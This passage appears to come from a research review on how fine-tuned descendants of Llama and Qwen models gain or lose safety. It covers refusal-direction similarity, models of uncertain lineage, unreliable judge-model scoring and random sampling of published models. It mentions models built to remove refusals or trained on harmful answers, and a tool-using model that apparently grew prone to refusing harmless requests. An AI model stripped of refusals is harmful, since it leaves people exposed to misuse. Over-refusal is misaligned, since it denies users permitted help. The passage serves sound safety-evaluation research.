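| CyberXP_Agent | assessing cyber threats | 3.8% | 0.86 | −2.0 |
| Abliterated | removing refusals | 3.4% | 1.00 | −1.9 |
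| APIGen-FC | calling software functions | 0.9% | 0.98 | −1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | following instructions | 2.4% | 0.98 | +6.2 |
| **Compared with Qwen3-1.7B (safety score 64.0)** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | competitive programming | 1.9% | 0.97 | −13.5 |
| hh_harmful | giving harmful answers | 0.2% | 0.98 | −2.7 |
| DynaGuard | screening content | 1.3% | 0.92 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | using tools | 0.1% | 0.71 | +18.5 |

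A model's purpose poorly predicted its safety. Among the Qwen models, the one trained for competitive programming lost 13.5 points, while the one trained on harmful answers lost only 2.7. The tool-using model gained 18.5 points but did 30 points worse on a test of answering harmless requests, so it had probably become more likely to refuse requests of all kinds.

Han and Takahashi found only a weak link between refusal directions and the overall decline in performance, with a rank correlation of −0.23 across the twelve models. Because overall performance is an average of four scores (safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning), this correlation is weak evidence about safety alone.

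For the safety score alone, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.5 across the twelve models and −0.8 among the eight Llama models. The further a Llama model's refusal direction had turned, the more safety it tended to have lost. But the four Qwen models show the opposite pattern, and the one whose direction had turned furthest became the safest.

#### Descendants of a different parent

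The strong correlation in the Llama group probably has a simpler explanation, which is that some of the models aren't descendants of the instruct model. Three of them have the same weight change, 18.3%. One is Llama's pretrained base, and the other two, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, were probably fine-tuned from that base. Their weights would then differ from the instruct model's by almost exactly as much as the base's do. The size of the change also fits, since Wang found that instruction training changed Llama-3.2-1B's weights by 16%.

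If so, these two models never had Meta's safety training, and their low scores don't show that fine-tuning destroyed it. Without the three models, the average loss of safety in the Llama group falls from 4.9 points to 0.9, and refusal-direction similarity ranges from 0.86 to 1.00 instead of from 0.18 to 1.00. The five remaining models are too few to show whether refusal directions predict safety.

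The same problem may affect a larger model in the study. Han and Takahashi also tested four descendants each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. One Llama descendant was trained on the same harmful data as the small Qwen model hh_harmful, but its refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.21, compared with 0.98 for hh_harmful. This Llama model may also have started from the pretrained base, because its weights differed from the instruct model's by 5.5%, and Wang's figure for the instruction training of Llama-3.1-8B was 4.5%. The gap in similarity may therefore not show that the same data affect two starting models very differently.

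The similarity figures depend heavily on how they are measured. For several models, measuring in a different layer or averaging over a different number of tokens changed the similarity by about 0.5, although the models' behaviour did not change.

#### How reliable the safety scores are

Three language models judged each answer, and the majority verdict was used. All three agreed on only 22% of the answers they labelled, and the majority sometimes counted an answer that began with an apology and a refusal as a successful attack. Differences of a few points between the tested models may therefore not reflect real differences in safety.

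Every prompt also began with the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests politely. This makes the comparison fair but, as with VISAGE, may overstate how safe the weights are. The instructions may be one reason the Abliterated model lost only 1.9 points. Another is that the instruct model already complied with about 44% of the harmful requests by this measure, so it had less safety to lose.

The larger models changed little on average. The four descendants of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.4 points higher for safety than their instruct model, and those of Qwen3.5-27B averaged 2.3 points lower than theirs, even though both groups included models built to refuse less. Averages can hide serious weaknesses in single models. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a published security model, built on Llama 3.1, that misses some disguised malicious scripts that Llama's instruct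 version catches.

### What made and found models can show

Researchers who make their own descendants know the starting model and the training data. They can change the seed, the data or the starting model one at a time to find out what caused a loss of safety. This is much harder with published models, as the three Llama models show, where even the parent may be uncertain. Han and Takahashi compared each Llama model with an instruct version, but they had no matched version trained on harmless data, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends using.

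Experiments rely heavily on a few datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, and on data chosen to cause harm, but many people fine-tune models to call software functions or write code in a particular style. Researchers can test the effects of such training in an experiment, but they need a survey to find out how common it is. A developer with several candidate models could combine both kinds of evidence by fine-tuning each candidate on the datasets people already use and checking whether the same candidate stays safest.

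A random sample of published models would give a better estimate of typical safety than a hand-picked one. If someone tested 60 models drawn at random from the 1,462 fine-tuned versions and adapters of Llama-3.2-1B, and none had an attack success rate above some limit, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 1,462 exceed it. But as many as 73 models could still exceed the limit, and a malicious user needs only one. The sample also would not cover models that people fine-tune and never publish.
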